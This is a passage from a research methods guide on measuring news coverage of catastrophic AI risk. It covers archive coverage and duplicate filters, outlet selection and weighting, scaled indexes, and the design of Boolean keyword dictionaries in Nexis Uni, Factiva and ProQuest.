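Despite these gaps, researchers use Nexis Uni more than any other archive. Buntain, Liebler and Webster found this when they reviewed content analyses of news from 2015 to 2020 that used databases. They also found that researchers rarely justified their choice of database or mentioned its limitations, according to *Liebler co-authors paper on news content analysis*, from Syracuse University's Newhouse School. Gilbert and colleagues checked only American newspapers, so Nexis Uni may be a better choice for other countries.

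### Source groups and search settings

All three archives let users combine search words with AND, OR and NOT, and restrict a search by date and publication. ProQuest also labels articles by document type. Iacoviello and Tong used these labels to keep news reports, commentaries and editorials but exclude advertisements.

Factiva's results screen shows a graph of hits by day, according to the University at Buffalo Libraries' *Factiva User Guide*. These are raw counts, so to calculate a share, the user needs a second search that finds everything the same outlets published, for example by searching for very common words.

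The archives also offer ready-made groups of sources, such as all English-language news. These save time, but the vendor decides what belongs in a group and can change it without telling users. For *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases* (2023), Karstens, Soules and Dietrich repeated the same searches roughly every week in 2019. In August and September, the number of Associated Press articles in Factiva's results rose by nearly half because the group "Associated Press – All Sources" had begun to include AP Photostream, a service that presents the news in photographs. This added results only from 2015 onward, so a chart made after the change would have shown AP's output jumping in 2015, even if its reporters had written no more than before.

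Nexis Uni searches everything by default, according to Radboud University Library's *Nexis Uni & other newspaper archives*, and its 17,000 sources include legal and business material. A search for "artificial intelligence" and "catastrophic risk" could therefore count court documents as news unless the user selects "News" or, better, names the publications to search.

Searching for outlets by name can also go wrong. Karstens and colleagues report that researchers updating a dataset of military disputes between states reused an old Nexis search that abbreviated Agence France-Presse as "AFP". The abbreviation had stopped working, so the first download for 2012 contained no articles from the agency. Nexis showed no warning, and the researchers discovered the problem only when they audited their results. After adding the missing articles, they identified 25 more incidents. One precaution is to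 count the hits from each outlet and investigate any outlet that has none.

The same query may also return different counts at different universities. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2015 study which found that one Factiva user could change settings that affected searches by everyone at the same institution. According to a 2026 ProQuest factsheet, the content available in TDM Studio depends on what each library holds.

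### What the duplicate filters do

Factiva's duplicate filter can be turned off or set to "Identical" or "Similar". With the filter off, the results list every article. HKUST Library's *Factiva* guide says "Identical" finds articles whose text is virtually the same, even if the headline and source differ, while "Similar" finds articles about the same topic. "Similar" can therefore group stories that aren't copies.

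In the earlier example, 40 newspapers reprinted a Reuters story about an AI warning. If the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* each wrote their own story about it and the archive held every version, a search would return 43 hits. "Identical" should reduce them to about three, the number of stories journalists wrote. "Similar" could reduce them to one, hiding that three newsrooms chose to cover the warning. This error would be largest in the busiest weeks, when many reporters write about the same event, so the filter would flatten the peaks a researcher wants to study.

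The Dow Jones guide *Factiva Search Form* says that duplicates remain accessible on the results pages, clearly marked, even when the duplicate filter is on. Anyone who copies a total from the screen should check whether it includes them.

Nexis Uni has a "Group Duplicates" switch. HKUST Library's *Nexis Uni* guide describes it but doesn't specify how similar two articles must be to count as duplicates. LexisNexis' *Deduplication in Newsdesk Searches and Newsletters* gives a threshold of 80% identical content for Newsdesk, a separate product. Newsdesk users can apply deduplication across all sources or only within each source. The second option would remove a newspaper's repeated versions of one article but keep copies in other newspapers.

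Commercial archives often hold several versions of the same article because publishers may supply more than one edition. *Deduplicating corpora* (2026) lists largely similar print and online versions, agency copy and syndication among the causes of duplicates. In *Texts and Images of Austerity in Britain. Deduplication Process* (2018), researchers at FAU, a German university, started with 24,743 articles from LexisNexis and had 18,353 after preparing the collection, a reduction of 26%. One step removed 1,705 articles by keeping the national edition's version over the Scottish or Irish one. Without such a step, an AI article that ran in three editions of a newspaper could be counted three times, and the newspaper's count could rise if the archive added a fourth edition, even if its coverage of AI stayed the same.

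For a published series, it is safer to leave the duplicate filters off and remove copies with a rule that others can read and repeat.

### How well the archives agree

Buntain and colleagues compared Factiva, Google News, NewsBank, Nexis Uni and ProQuest. They found considerable differences in the number of stories, the places and types of media represented, and the coverage of a specific news event. Counts from Factiva and ProQuest are therefore not interchangeable, and switching from one to the other partway through a series would probably cause a sudden rise or drop in the count.

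Repeating a search in the same archive can also return different totals. Karstens and colleagues searched for articles published between 2011 and 2018, so the totals should have stayed almost constant during the months of the test. In Nexis Uni, the total for a search covering several sources varied by 7,606 articles, or 8% of its highest value of about 92,000. For Associated Press articles, the difference was 453 out of about 416,000, or 0.1%. Factiva's totals varied less on most searches, apart from the jump in AP results. Karstens and colleagues couldn't explain the smaller variations in either archive.

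Factiva also sometimes returned a different number of articles for 1 January alone than for all of January narrowed to that day. Monthly totals should be less affected, since only articles near the start or end of a month can be counted in the wrong one. The dates printed on the articles would be worth checking for a daily chart of the reaction to the extinction statement of 30 May 2023.

None of these comparisons shows how many published articles are missing from every archive, because that requires checking the newspapers themselves. *Hard or Soft Searching?* (Roy, Faulkner and Finlay, 2007) compared searching an electronic database with searching by hand, using a sample of eleven daily newspapers from November 2004 to April 2005. A 2013 study, *Database Search Results Can Differ from Newspaper Microfilm*, reached the conclusion stated in its title. Contracts have changed so often since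 then that old miss rates would be a poor guide to today's archives.

A small check of this kind takes a day or two. The researcher picks some dates, goes through the newspaper's printed pages or website for those dates, and lists every article that mentions AI, because articles about catastrophic risk alone would be too rare to give a useful sample. The researcher then searches the archive for an unusual phrase from each article rather than its headline, since print and online headlines often differ. If 5 out of 50 articles are missing, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%.

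The check is most useful when it covers both early and late years. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 30%, steady coverage would appear to fall by 22%.

### Downloading and classifying articles

A researcher who can read an article in one of these archives may not have the right to process it with a program. George Mason University's *Text & Data Mining Sources* lists Factiva, Nexis Uni and ProQuest among the services that prohibit text mining through their ordinary search pages. NYU Libraries' *Can I text mine the Wall Street Journal?* warns that if someone scrapes Factiva, everyone at NYU would lose access to it.

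Downloading by hand is slow. UMD Libraries' *Guide to Nexis Uni* gives limits of 100 articles at a time and 2,500 a day, so 30,000 hits would take 300 downloads spread over 12 days. The University of Maryland's licence also forbids using the articles with generative AI, so a student there could label them by hand but could not paste them into a chatbot to find the ones about catastrophic AI risk. Under the licence described in City, University of London's *Nexis UK* guide, users must delete downloaded articles after 90 days, which makes it hard to recheck the labels if a reviewer questions them a year later.

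LexisNexis also sells access through an API, an interface that lets programs request articles, and through Nexis Data Lab, where researchers run their code on the vendor's system. NYU Libraries' *LexisNexis REST API* says NYU researchers may mine the text only through the API, and NYU Libraries give a limit of 2,500 requests a day. Data Lab users can take away their analysis, their code and a list of the documents, according to LexisNexis' *Make the most of this powerful research tool for universities*. Before paying for either, a researcher should get written confirmation of which language models, if any, the contract allows.

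Factiva also has an API, but an ordinary library subscription may not include it. NTU Library in Singapore says its subscription excludes text mining, bulk downloads and the API, and NYU refers anyone interested to Dow Jones for pricing.

ProQuest's TDM Studio has the clearest terms for machine classification. According to the University of Toronto Map & Data Library's *What is Proquest TDM Studio?*, a researcher can build up to ten datasets of two million documents each and analyse them in Python or R. *Text Mine ProQuest with ChatGPT* (2025), a post from Columbia University's libraries, reports that ProQuest added GPT models as a trial feature on 13 June 2025. ProQuest's 2026 factsheet lists GPT-4o, now an old model. Iacoviello and Tong used TDM Studio to collect 4.6 million of the 8.5 million articles published by the three newspapers they studied, and scored them with a smaller version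 of GPT-4o.

The articles have to stay inside TDM Studio, but ProQuest's *Supplemental Terms of Use*, updated on 6 July 2026, let researchers export "derived data", such as summaries and facts extracted from the text, for research and publication. A table with each article's date, outlet and label appears to qualify. CMU Libraries list an export limit of 15 megabytes a week, and Brown University Library lists 30. At about 100 characters a row, even the lower limit allows rows for 150,000 articles a week, which is plenty for a series on catastrophic AI risk.

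Exporting a classifier is harder. The November 2024 version of ProQuest's terms prohibited the export of any model trained on publications from a list that included the *Wall Street Journal*. The 2026 version mentions only large language models, but it prohibits exporting one trained on any publisher's content without that publisher's permission. A small statistical classifier might now be exportable even when a fine-tuned language model is not. Neither restriction applies to prompting an existing model, because that involves no training.

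*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) used TDM Studio to collect news articles about AI. After several exclusions, a search for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" produced 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The wider collection had 799 articles from Britain and 1,068 from Canada. These counts depend on which outlets were in the database and on Paluch's decision to keep only those that a media-rating company had given a political label, so they don't show that British journalists ignored AI.

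### The publishers' own interfaces

Some newspapers let programs request article data directly. The *Guardian*'s Open Platform supplies the text of its articles, while the *New York Times* Archive API supplies only metadata, such as each article's title and date (Klimin, 2026, *ReGKG-2025*).

The *Guardian*'s interface makes it easy to test a coding rule, because a researcher can search, read and classify the articles without going through a library. The researcher still needs to check the terms of use before sending the text to a language model. A series built from these articles measures one newspaper's interest in AI risk, and a single enthusiastic or sceptical editor could shift it.

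Metadata from the *New York Times* lists what the newspaper published. Researchers can use it to get the total number of articles when calculating a share, or to find articles that Factiva or ProQuest lacks. They can't use it to tell whether an article mentions extinction in its tenth paragraph.

### When to pay

An open database is enough for tracking online news since 2008, provided that it includes the chosen outlets and they don't block its crawler. Media Cloud can show whether free news sites wrote more about AI catastrophe in 2023 than in 2022, and a paid archive would add little beyond a check on that result. An open database may be better than a paid archive for sites that publish only on the web.

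A commercial archive is worth the money for a longer series, or for one that depends on newspapers behind paywalls. It is hard to study how the American business press covered AI risk without the *Wall Street Journal*. Factiva has the widest selection for counting hits. TDM Studio has fewer newspapers but lets researchers run a model on the articles, so it is usually better for separating stories mainly about catastrophic AI risk from passing mentions, if it has the newspapers they need.

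The cost is hard to learn in advance. Gilbert and colleagues left prices out of their comparison because non-disclosure agreements usually keep them secret. Smaller services publish theirs. Klimin found that in October 2026 NewsData.io charged $349.99 a month for two years of past articles and $1,299.99 for ten years, with discounts of up to 90% for academics. But these plans limit the number of requests, and a long archive doesn't help if it lacks the newspapers being studied.

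Many university researchers already have access to at least one commercial archive, so the first step is to ask a librarian which products the library has and what the licence allows. It makes sense to run the query in Media Cloud and read a sample of the hits before paying for more access. If half of them are film reviews, the search terms need refining, because they will also return film reviews in a more expensive archive.

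## Choosing and weighting outlets

In the same month, stories about catastrophic AI risk might make up 2% of a technology site's output, 0.4% of a national newspaper's and 0.1% of a local paper's. A share for "the news media" therefore depends on which outlets the researcher includes and how the researcher weights them.

| Outlets | Question the count answers | Likely effect on the share of AI-risk stories |
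|---|---|---|
| Everything in the archive | How much text on the subject did this archive collect? | Hard to predict, since the busiest sites dominate |
| A curated national collection | How much did one country's media write about it? | Depends on what the curators included |
| The largest outlets by audience | How much did the most popular outlets offer their readers? | Probably lowers it, because popular sites carry a lot of sport and celebrity news |
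| A few elite newspapers | How much did the papers that politicians and other journalists read write about it? | Probably raises it, because these papers employ technology and policy reporters |
| A sample stratified by region, politics and type | How much did the press as a whole write, and how do its parts differ? | Small, if each group has the right weight |

Including technology sites or local newspapers can change the result a lot. Technology sites raise the share because they write so much about AI. Local papers lower it because they write mostly about councils, courts and sport, but many of them can reprint the same agency story on one day. Including them therefore tends to lower the series in ordinary weeks and make its spikes sharper.

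### Everything, or a curated list

An archive's full list of sources is rarely a good list of a country's news outlets. In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) tried to list nearly all the outlets in ten Western countries. They started from ABYZ News Links, a directory of news websites, checked it against Media Cloud and against sites that an Amazon service labelled as news or media, and removed aggregators. This gave 11,967 domains. Their main analysis used only the 4,578 domains where politics made up at least a quarter of the stories. That rule suits a study of political accountability, but in a study of AI risk it might remove the technology sites that write about AI most.

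A long list of outlets also contains fewer independent newsrooms than it seems to. Matter and Widmer scored pairs of outlets from 0 to 1 on how similar they were in the events they covered. Pairs with the same owner averaged 0.42, compared with 0.04 for pairs with different owners. Among pairs whose ownership changed, the score was 0.33 higher while the two outlets shared an owner. If a hundred local papers from one chain cover AI, that is therefore weak evidence that a hundred editors took an interest in it. A researcher can include one or two papers from each chain, or give the whole chain the weight of a single outlet.

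Curated collections save most of this work. *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses Media Cloud's national collection for the United States to gather 6.3 million headlines about some 250 large companies. But Bermejo and colleagues write that some collections are carefully maintained while others are left over from experiments, and that the archive is skewed towards the topics and regions its team and collaborators study.

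*Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (Yousuf and Habib, 2026) studies how outlets in six African and Asian countries follow leading Western ones. Media Cloud's collection for Bangladesh lacked the country's leading English-language dailies, so Yousuf and Habib chose three Bangladeshi outlets by hand and measured their coverage from page titles in GDELT. As a check, they calculated the same title-based measure for every other outlet in the study. Anyone who had used the ready-made collection without reading its list of outlets would have missed the gap. Saving that list on the day of the search is also worthwhile, because curators keep editing it.

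### The most visited outlets

*Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (Damião, Franco and colleagues, 2026) chose outlets by audience to study coverage of the 2024 European Parliament elections. For each of five countries, it took the 20 most visited sites in the "Newspapers" category of Semrush, a web-traffic service, removed social media and search engines, and searched Media Cloud for election stories from the rest.

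| Country | Sites on the list | Sites with election stories in Media Cloud | Those sites' share of the list's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 15 | 12 | 92.5% |
| Ireland | 15 | 11 | 90.4% |
| Austria | 16 | 12 | 85.3% |
| Portugal | 16 | 10 | 67.6% |
| Poland | 16 | 8 | 50.1% |

In Poland, half of the list's visits went to sites with no election stories in the results. Some of the missing outlets are in Media Cloud's directory. The archive may not have collected their stories, or the outlets may not have written about the election, since the Polish list includes celebrity gossip sites and the Irish one includes a site for death notices.

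A count of AI-risk stories will return zero for many outlets, and a second search for all stories from those outlets can explain why. If the archive holds thousands of stories from an outlet and none is about AI risk, the zero is real and the outlet should stay in the denominator. If the archive holds no stories from an outlet, that outlet is missing from the data. The researcher can then report how much of the audience the remaining outlets reach, as Damião and colleagues do.

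They also counted some foreign outlets in countries with the same main language, such as British newspapers in Ireland and *Der Spiegel* in Austria as well as Germany. This makes sense for studying what Irish and Austrian readers could see, but not what local journalists wrote.

Audience rankings reflect the period in which they were measured. Damião and colleagues used visits from January 2025 to choose outlets for an election in June 2024, and the seven-month gap probably matters little. For a series that starts in 2015, the same ranking would favour outlets that had grown by 2025 and leave out those that were popular earlier but had since declined.

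### Elite newspapers and stratified samples

Using a few elite newspapers is the cheapest option and may suit a study of what policymakers read, but one paper's habits can be mistaken for a trend. Andres-Escayola, Ghirelli and colleagues (2023), in *Get your bearings*, tested this risk with indexes of economic policy uncertainty for Spain and several Latin American countries. They estimated how GDP responds to a rise in uncertainty, first with an index built from all their newspapers and then with indexes built from one local paper each. The single-paper results often fell outside the range of plausible values (a 68% credible band) from the full index.

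The journal version of this research, *Using Newspapers for Textual Indicators*, reports that adding newspapers makes such deviations less likely. Seven local papers allow 127 possible combinations. These tests use the full set of papers as the benchmark, so they show that one paper can misrepresent the full set, but not that the full set is accurate.

Relying on a single newspaper is even riskier when the subject is rare. If a newspaper publishes 4,000 stories a month and 0.1% are about catastrophic AI risk, it publishes about 4 such stories a month, and chance alone could easily make the count 2 one month and 6 the next. Ten such newspapers would publish about 40, and chance would typically move that total by about 6 in either direction.

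A stratified sample is better for describing the press as a whole. The researcher divides a full list of outlets into groups, for example by region, political leaning and type, and picks enough from each group to study it separately. Small groups then make up a larger share of the sample than of the press, so an overall figure needs weights to correct for this. For AI risk, separate series for technology sites, national newspapers and local newspapers would be sensible, since their levels of coverage are likely to differ so much.

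### Fixed and open panels

A fixed panel has the same outlets every month, and the archive covers each of them for the whole period. An open panel has whichever outlets the archive holds in a given month.

The main problem with an open panel is that adding or dropping outlets can change measured coverage even when no outlet changes what it publishes. Using shares instead of raw counts doesn't solve this. Suppose a panel starts with ten general newspapers that each devote 0.2% of their stories to AI risk. If the archive then adds ten technology sites that publish just as many stories and devote 2% of them to AI risk, the panel's share rises from 0.2% to 1.1%.

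Baker and colleagues used ten newspapers for their main monthly index and the Newsbank archive, with around 1,500 American newspapers, for a daily version that needs the extra articles. They preferred the ten papers for the main index because papers entered and left Newsbank and the total grew greatly, which could make the two indexes diverge over the years. Monthly averages of the daily index correlate with the main index at 0.85, so the two mostly rise and fall together, but their long-term trends could still differ.

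A fixed panel leaves out papers that closed during the period and, more importantly for AI, outlets that started after the series began. If much of the growth in writing about AI risk took place on new technology sites, a panel of newspapers that all existed in 2010 would understate that growth. Starting the series later allows the panel to include more outlets but shortens the series.

Few outlets are free of gaps in any archive, so a fixed panel needs a rule for missing weeks. In every country except Bangladesh, Yousuf and Habib chose the three general-interest national outlets with the most stories, provided that Media Cloud had stories from them in at least 80% of weeks. Over the study's 149 weeks, an outlet could qualify with 29 weeks missing, even if they all came at the end. Requiring 80% in every calendar year would largely prevent such long gaps.

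Yousuf and Habib compared the outlets in all six countries with a core group of four: the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Guardian* and BBC News. The *Post* dropped out of the core series after 4 March 2024, about 71% of the way through the study. When an outlet drops out partway through, a researcher can remove it from the whole series or correct for the break.

For AI risk, the fixed panel should supply the main series, and the open panel should serve as a check on it. If only the open panel shows a rise, the next step is to see which outlets had just joined it.

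### Weighting the outlets

Even with a fixed panel, researchers can combine the outlets into one figure in several ways. The table gives invented numbers for a panel of three.

| | Technology site | National newspaper | Local newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories published | 500 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Stories about AI risk | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Share | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Portion of the panel's audience | 10% | 70% | 20% |
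| Portion of the country's outlets that are of this type | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Adding up the stories gives 32 out of 7,500, or 0.43%. The national newspaper dominates this figure because it publishes two-thirds of the stories. A simple average of the three shares is higher, at 0.83%, because the technology site counts as much as the national newspaper. Weighting by audience gives 0.50%. Weighting by how common each type of outlet is gives 0.24%, which is the best estimate for the average outlet in the country.

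The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, although none of them is wrong. Two published shares can therefore be compared only if they were calculated with the same weights.

Audience weights should normally stay the same for the whole series. If they change every year, the series can rise because readers moved to a technology site, even if no outlet wrote more about AI. The weights are only a rough guide to exposure, because traffic figures count all visitors to a site, and most of them may never open a story about AI.

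### Dividing by each paper's own variation

Baker and colleagues combine their ten newspapers in a different way, which other researchers have since adopted. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each newspaper and month, divide the number of matching articles by the number of all articles. For some newspapers outside the United States, the archive can't supply the total, so they divide by the number of articles containing the word "today".
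2. Calculate the standard deviation of each newspaper's monthly shares over a fixed period, in their case 1985 to 2009. The standard deviation measures how far the monthly values typically lie from their average.
3. Divide all of the newspaper's monthly shares by its standard deviation.
4. Average the results across the newspapers for each month.
5. Multiply the whole series by a constant that makes its mean over the fixed period equal to 100.

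As a formula, with N newspapers:

index = (100 ÷ M) × (1 ÷ N) × sum over newspapers of (share ÷ standard deviation)

M is the mean of the averages from step 4 over the fixed period. The following example uses two invented newspapers and a fixed period of only four months.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the four months | 0.8%, 1.2%, 0.8%, 1.2% | 0.08%, 0.12%, 0.08%, 0.12% |
| Mean share | 1.0% | 0.10% |
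| Standard deviation | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| Mean share ÷ standard deviation | 5 | 5 |
| Share in a new month | 1.4% | 0.20% |
| New share ÷ standard deviation | 7 | 10 |

The average for the new month is 8.5 and the average for the fixed period is 5, so the index is 8.5 × 100 ÷ 5 = 170. Paper B accounts for most of the rise in the index, even though its share rose by only 0.1 percentage points and Paper A's rose by 0.4. The simple average of the two shares rose 45%, from 0.55% to 0.80%, while the index rose 70%.

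The index doesn't show the absolute level of coverage, such as whether the subject took up one story in a hundred or one in ten thousand. It would still be 170 if both papers had published ten times as many stories on the subject in every month.

In return, no newspaper dominates the index simply because it covers the subject heavily or erratically. That trade-off is worthwhile for economic policy uncertainty, which newspapers have written about for decades. For catastrophic AI risk, the method can give badly misleading results because many papers hardly mentioned the subject in earlier years.

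Suppose a paper published 1,000 stories a month over a fixed period of 84 months, and only one story in the whole period was about catastrophic AI risk. The standard deviation of its monthly share would be about 0.011 percentage points, so a later month with a share of 0.5% would score about 46. A paper with a standard deviation of 0.05 points would score 10 for the same share. The paper that had almost ignored the subject would count more than four times as much as the one that had covered it regularly. If a paper had published nothing on the subject, its score could not be calculated, because its standard deviation would be zero.

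For this subject, a plain average of the shares is safer than the scaled index. Anyone who wants the scaled index should choose a period in which every newspaper covered the subject and also publish the unscaled shares.

### The AI Uncertainty Index

*The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) applies the scaling method to news about AI to build the AI Uncertainty Index, using 20 outlets from Factiva. Ten are American, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, seven are British, and the other three are Agence France-Presse, DW News and Euronews. In a shorter account in *Uncertainty* (2026), Reyes explains that widely circulated sources keep the measure stable and comparable. Two of the 20, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, are news agencies, so the index can count an agency story again when one of the newspapers reprints it.

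Reyes started with 34,187 articles that Factiva had labelled as being about AI, dated from January 1979 to April 2025. The index leaves out opinion columns, editorials, interviews and reviews, among other formats. An article must also contain at least one term from each of three groups:

| Group | Some of the terms |
|---|---|
| AI | "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatgpt", "openai", "nvidia" |
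| Economy | `econom*`, `employ*`, `job*`, `productivit*`, `wage*`, "growth", "recession" |
| Uncertainty | `uncert*`, `risk*`, `unpredict*`, `volat*`, `unknown*` |

An appendix gives a longer version of the lists, with words such as "fear" and "concern" in the uncertainty group. Anyone reproducing the index would need to know which version produced the published figures.

The index has a mean of 100 for January 2016 to December 2022. Reyes highlights peaks in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Reyes averages only the outlets that have data for a given month, so the outlets included can change from month to month even though the list is fixed. *AI Uncertainty (AIU) Index*, the page that hosts the data, states that a zero means no article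 passed all three filters that month, and that the articles were those in Factiva as of January 2026. Both notes are worth copying because they let readers tell a quiet month from one with missing data and know which version of the archive was used.

The index measures uncertainty about AI's economic effects, such as changes in jobs, wages and productivity, rather than coverage of catastrophe. It would exclude a biologist's article about AI and pandemic viruses because the article is an opinion piece. It could include a news report on human extinction if the report contained the words "risk" and "jobs".

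The index alone can't show how much of its jump in May 2023 came from stories about extinction. In Reyes's statistical model of the economy, the index exceeded its predicted value by more that month than in any other except January 2025. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also testified before the US Senate that month. Reyes's list of events includes the testimony but not the statement.

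Reyes also built a version without the uncertainty terms, and it explained 99% of the variation in the full index. The economic analysis therefore uses only the part of the index that the simpler version can't explain. But the published series in effect measures how much these outlets wrote about AI and the economy, which would also explain why its correlation with Baker and colleagues' index is only 0.2. Requiring a word such as "risk" hardly changed the shape of the series, and would probably do just as little to separate stories about catastrophe from other news about AI.

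## Writing and testing a keyword dictionary

A search for catastrophic AI risk needs narrower words than "risk" and "unknown". A dictionary is a fixed list of search terms with rules for combining them. For this subject, it needs one list of terms for AI, another for catastrophe, a rule for how close together terms from the two lists must appear, and possibly some exclusions.

### The AI list

One way to write the AI list is to start from official documents. For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Yanhui Shen took terms from the EU AI Act, the OECD and two standards bodies and adapted them to the language of business news. Shen's list has 33 terms, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition".

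Short terms cause the most trouble. Shen counts "AI" only when both letters are capitals, which avoids the surname Ai and web addresses ending in ".ai". The list omits "LLM" because it can mean a law degree as well as a large language model. But Factiva searches ignore capitals and treat full stops as optional (Dow Jones guide, 2012), so searching for "AI" there should also find articles about the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei.

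Allaham and colleagues took their list from news stories instead. They collected *New York Times* articles containing "A.I." or "Artificial Intelligence", extracted the most frequent phrases, and picked out 31 relevant ones. They did the same with 2,724 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, which added nine more. This method finds the words reporters use, but it misses any that came into use after the articles were published. The incidents ended in June 2023, while the search using the list ran to October 2024.

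The length of the AI keyword list matters less for this subject than for AI news in general, because a story warning of human extinction from AI will nearly always contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Adding "speech recognition" will find few more stories.

### What a broad list of risk words measures

Shen's second list has 22 families of words, such as "risk", "danger", "threat", "crisis", "worry" and "doubt", which make 139 search terms when grammatical variants are included. An article qualifies if it contains at least one term from each list, anywhere in the text. Of 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles published from January 2016 to December 2025, 7,787 (2%) qualified. The yearly share rose almost 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

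Some of these articles aren't about AI risk. One, on Harvard's endowment, matched because it mentions government threats to universities and, separately, MIT's reference to the "beneficial use of artificial intelligence". Another covers Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard and mentions AI only as background.

To find out what the 7,787 articles were about, Shen used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. It produced 18 topics. Shen read the 20 articles that most strongly represented each topic and marked an article as relevant if its title identified a harm from AI or at least one full paragraph explained one. Across the 18 topics, that adds up to 165 relevant articles out of 360, or 46%. The most typical articles on each topic are not a random sample, so this figure doesn't estimate precision. The rule was also much looser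 than one for catastrophe, and it counted an article about a Hollywood strike as relevant because actors and writers feared that AI would take their work.

Shen dropped four topics with few relevant articles and matched the other 14 to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Shen used software to convert each topic's main words and each of the repository's 24 risk descriptions into numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar each topic was to each description and set the weaker matches to zero. Every topic scored zero for the domain covering AI safety, failures and limitations, so there is no series for that domain.

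The *Journal* articles included some coverage of catastrophe. One is headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". Such stories apparently didn't form their own topic, and the model grouped them with others that used similar words. The topic whose top words include "human", "model" and "chatgpt" counted entirely toward misuse and toward privacy and security. The misinformation series peaks around events such as the EU AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 AI safety summit.

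The rise to 7.70% therefore shows that more *Journal* articles mentioned both AI and something worrying, but not how many were about extinction, loss of control or mass deaths. Counting those articles requires a dictionary that includes terms for those outcomes.

### The catastrophe list

Each part of the definition needs its own terms.

| Part of the subject | Possible terms | Likely false hits |
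|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "human extinction", "risk of extinction", "wipe out humanity", "end of the human race" | Climate stories, film reviews |
| Loss of control | "loss of control", "rogue AI", "AI takeover" | Car crashes, company takeovers |
| Mass deaths | "bioweapon", "biological weapon", "mass casualties" | War reporting, medical research |
| General terms | "existential risk", "existential threat", "AI doomsday", "AI apocalypse" | Threats to a business, fiction |

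"Superintelligence" could go in the AI list or the danger list, but it shouldn't go in both. Otherwise a single use of the word would satisfy both halves of the search, and a story about a company hiring for its superintelligence team would count as coverage of catastrophic AI risk. The word works better in the AI list, because a story must then also contain a danger term to be counted.

Word endings need checking as well. An asterisk after "catastroph" finds every longer form in Factiva, but ProQuest limits the asterisk to five extra letters, according to its *Search Tips*, so a ProQuest search would find "catastrophic" but not "catastrophically", which adds six.

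### Joining the two lists

The loosest rule accepts any story that contains a term from each list anywhere in its text. Requiring both terms in the same paragraph would probably remove the Harvard article, since its mentions of threats and AI are unrelated. Requiring the terms to appear within ten words of each other is stricter.

| Rule | Nexis Uni | Factiva | ProQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same article | `and` | `and` | `AND` |
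| Same paragraph | `w/p` | `same` | `NEAR/75` is a rough substitute |
| Within 10 words, in either order | `w/10` | `near10` | `NEAR/10` |

Similar operators can behave differently in different archives. In Nexis Uni, `w/p` means within about 75 words, according to LexisNexis' *Connector Order and Priority* (2020), while Factiva's `same` requires the terms to be in the same paragraph. Newspaper paragraphs are often only a sentence long, so the Factiva search may be much stricter. Both archives have `w/10`, but University at Buffalo Libraries note that in Factiva the terms must appear in the order the user typed them. If `AI w/10 extinction` were copied from Nexis Uni to Factiva, it would still find "AI could cause human extinction" but would miss "the risk of extinction from AI".

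The next table uses the same hypothetical month as before, in which 150 of 50,000 stories were about catastrophic AI risk. The numbers are invented, but real searches should follow the same pattern.

| Search | Hits | Relevant hits | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI list alone | 2,500 | 148 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| AI and broad risk words, same article | 900 | 140 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| AI and catastrophe terms, same article | 260 | 128 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
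| As above, excluding words about films | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AI and catastrophe terms, same paragraph | 170 | 112 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| AI and catastrophe terms, within 10 words | 90 | 70 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

The same-article rule is better if people or a language model will read the hits, because they can discard false ones but can't recover stories the search missed. If the number of hits will be charted without review, a stricter rule may be better, provided its precision and recall stay steady over the years. The ten-word rule favours stories that state the danger in one sentence, such as short news reports, over long features that build up to it.

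Archive search operators can help find stories mainly about the subject, though they will lower recall. Factiva's `hlp=` restricts a term to the headline and opening paragraphs, and Nexis Uni's `atleast3(extinction)` requires the word to appear at least three times.

### Exclusions

Excluding every story that contains "film" or "movie" can remove important warnings along with reviews. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. Nerlich (2023) notes in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* that the film *Transcendence* inspired the article. A search that excluded those words would probably miss this article, one of the best-known early stories on the subject. Excluding "Terminator" would be just as risky, because some tabloids used the name for Cambridge's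 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Excluding a newspaper's film section or a document type such as "review" is safer, if the archive labels them reliably. Ready-made filters can remove more than you would expect from their names. Factiva's option for leaving out obituaries, sports and calendars also drops letters, some of which might be about AI risk.

### The order of AND and OR

On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched Nexis for news about AI as an existential risk, using this string:

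```
'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence'
```

The search found over 2,000 articles in English-language news since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The search string has no brackets, so the result depends on whether the archive processes AND or OR first.

| Archive | Order of processing | How it reads the string |
|---|---|---|
| Nexis | OR, AND, AND NOT | "existential risk" AND (AI OR "artificial intelligence") |
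| Factiva | NOT, AND, OR | ("existential risk" AND AI) OR "artificial intelligence" |
| ProQuest | AND, OR, NOT | ("existential risk" AND AI) OR "artificial intelligence" |
| Media Cloud | Its search guide gives no order | Unclear |

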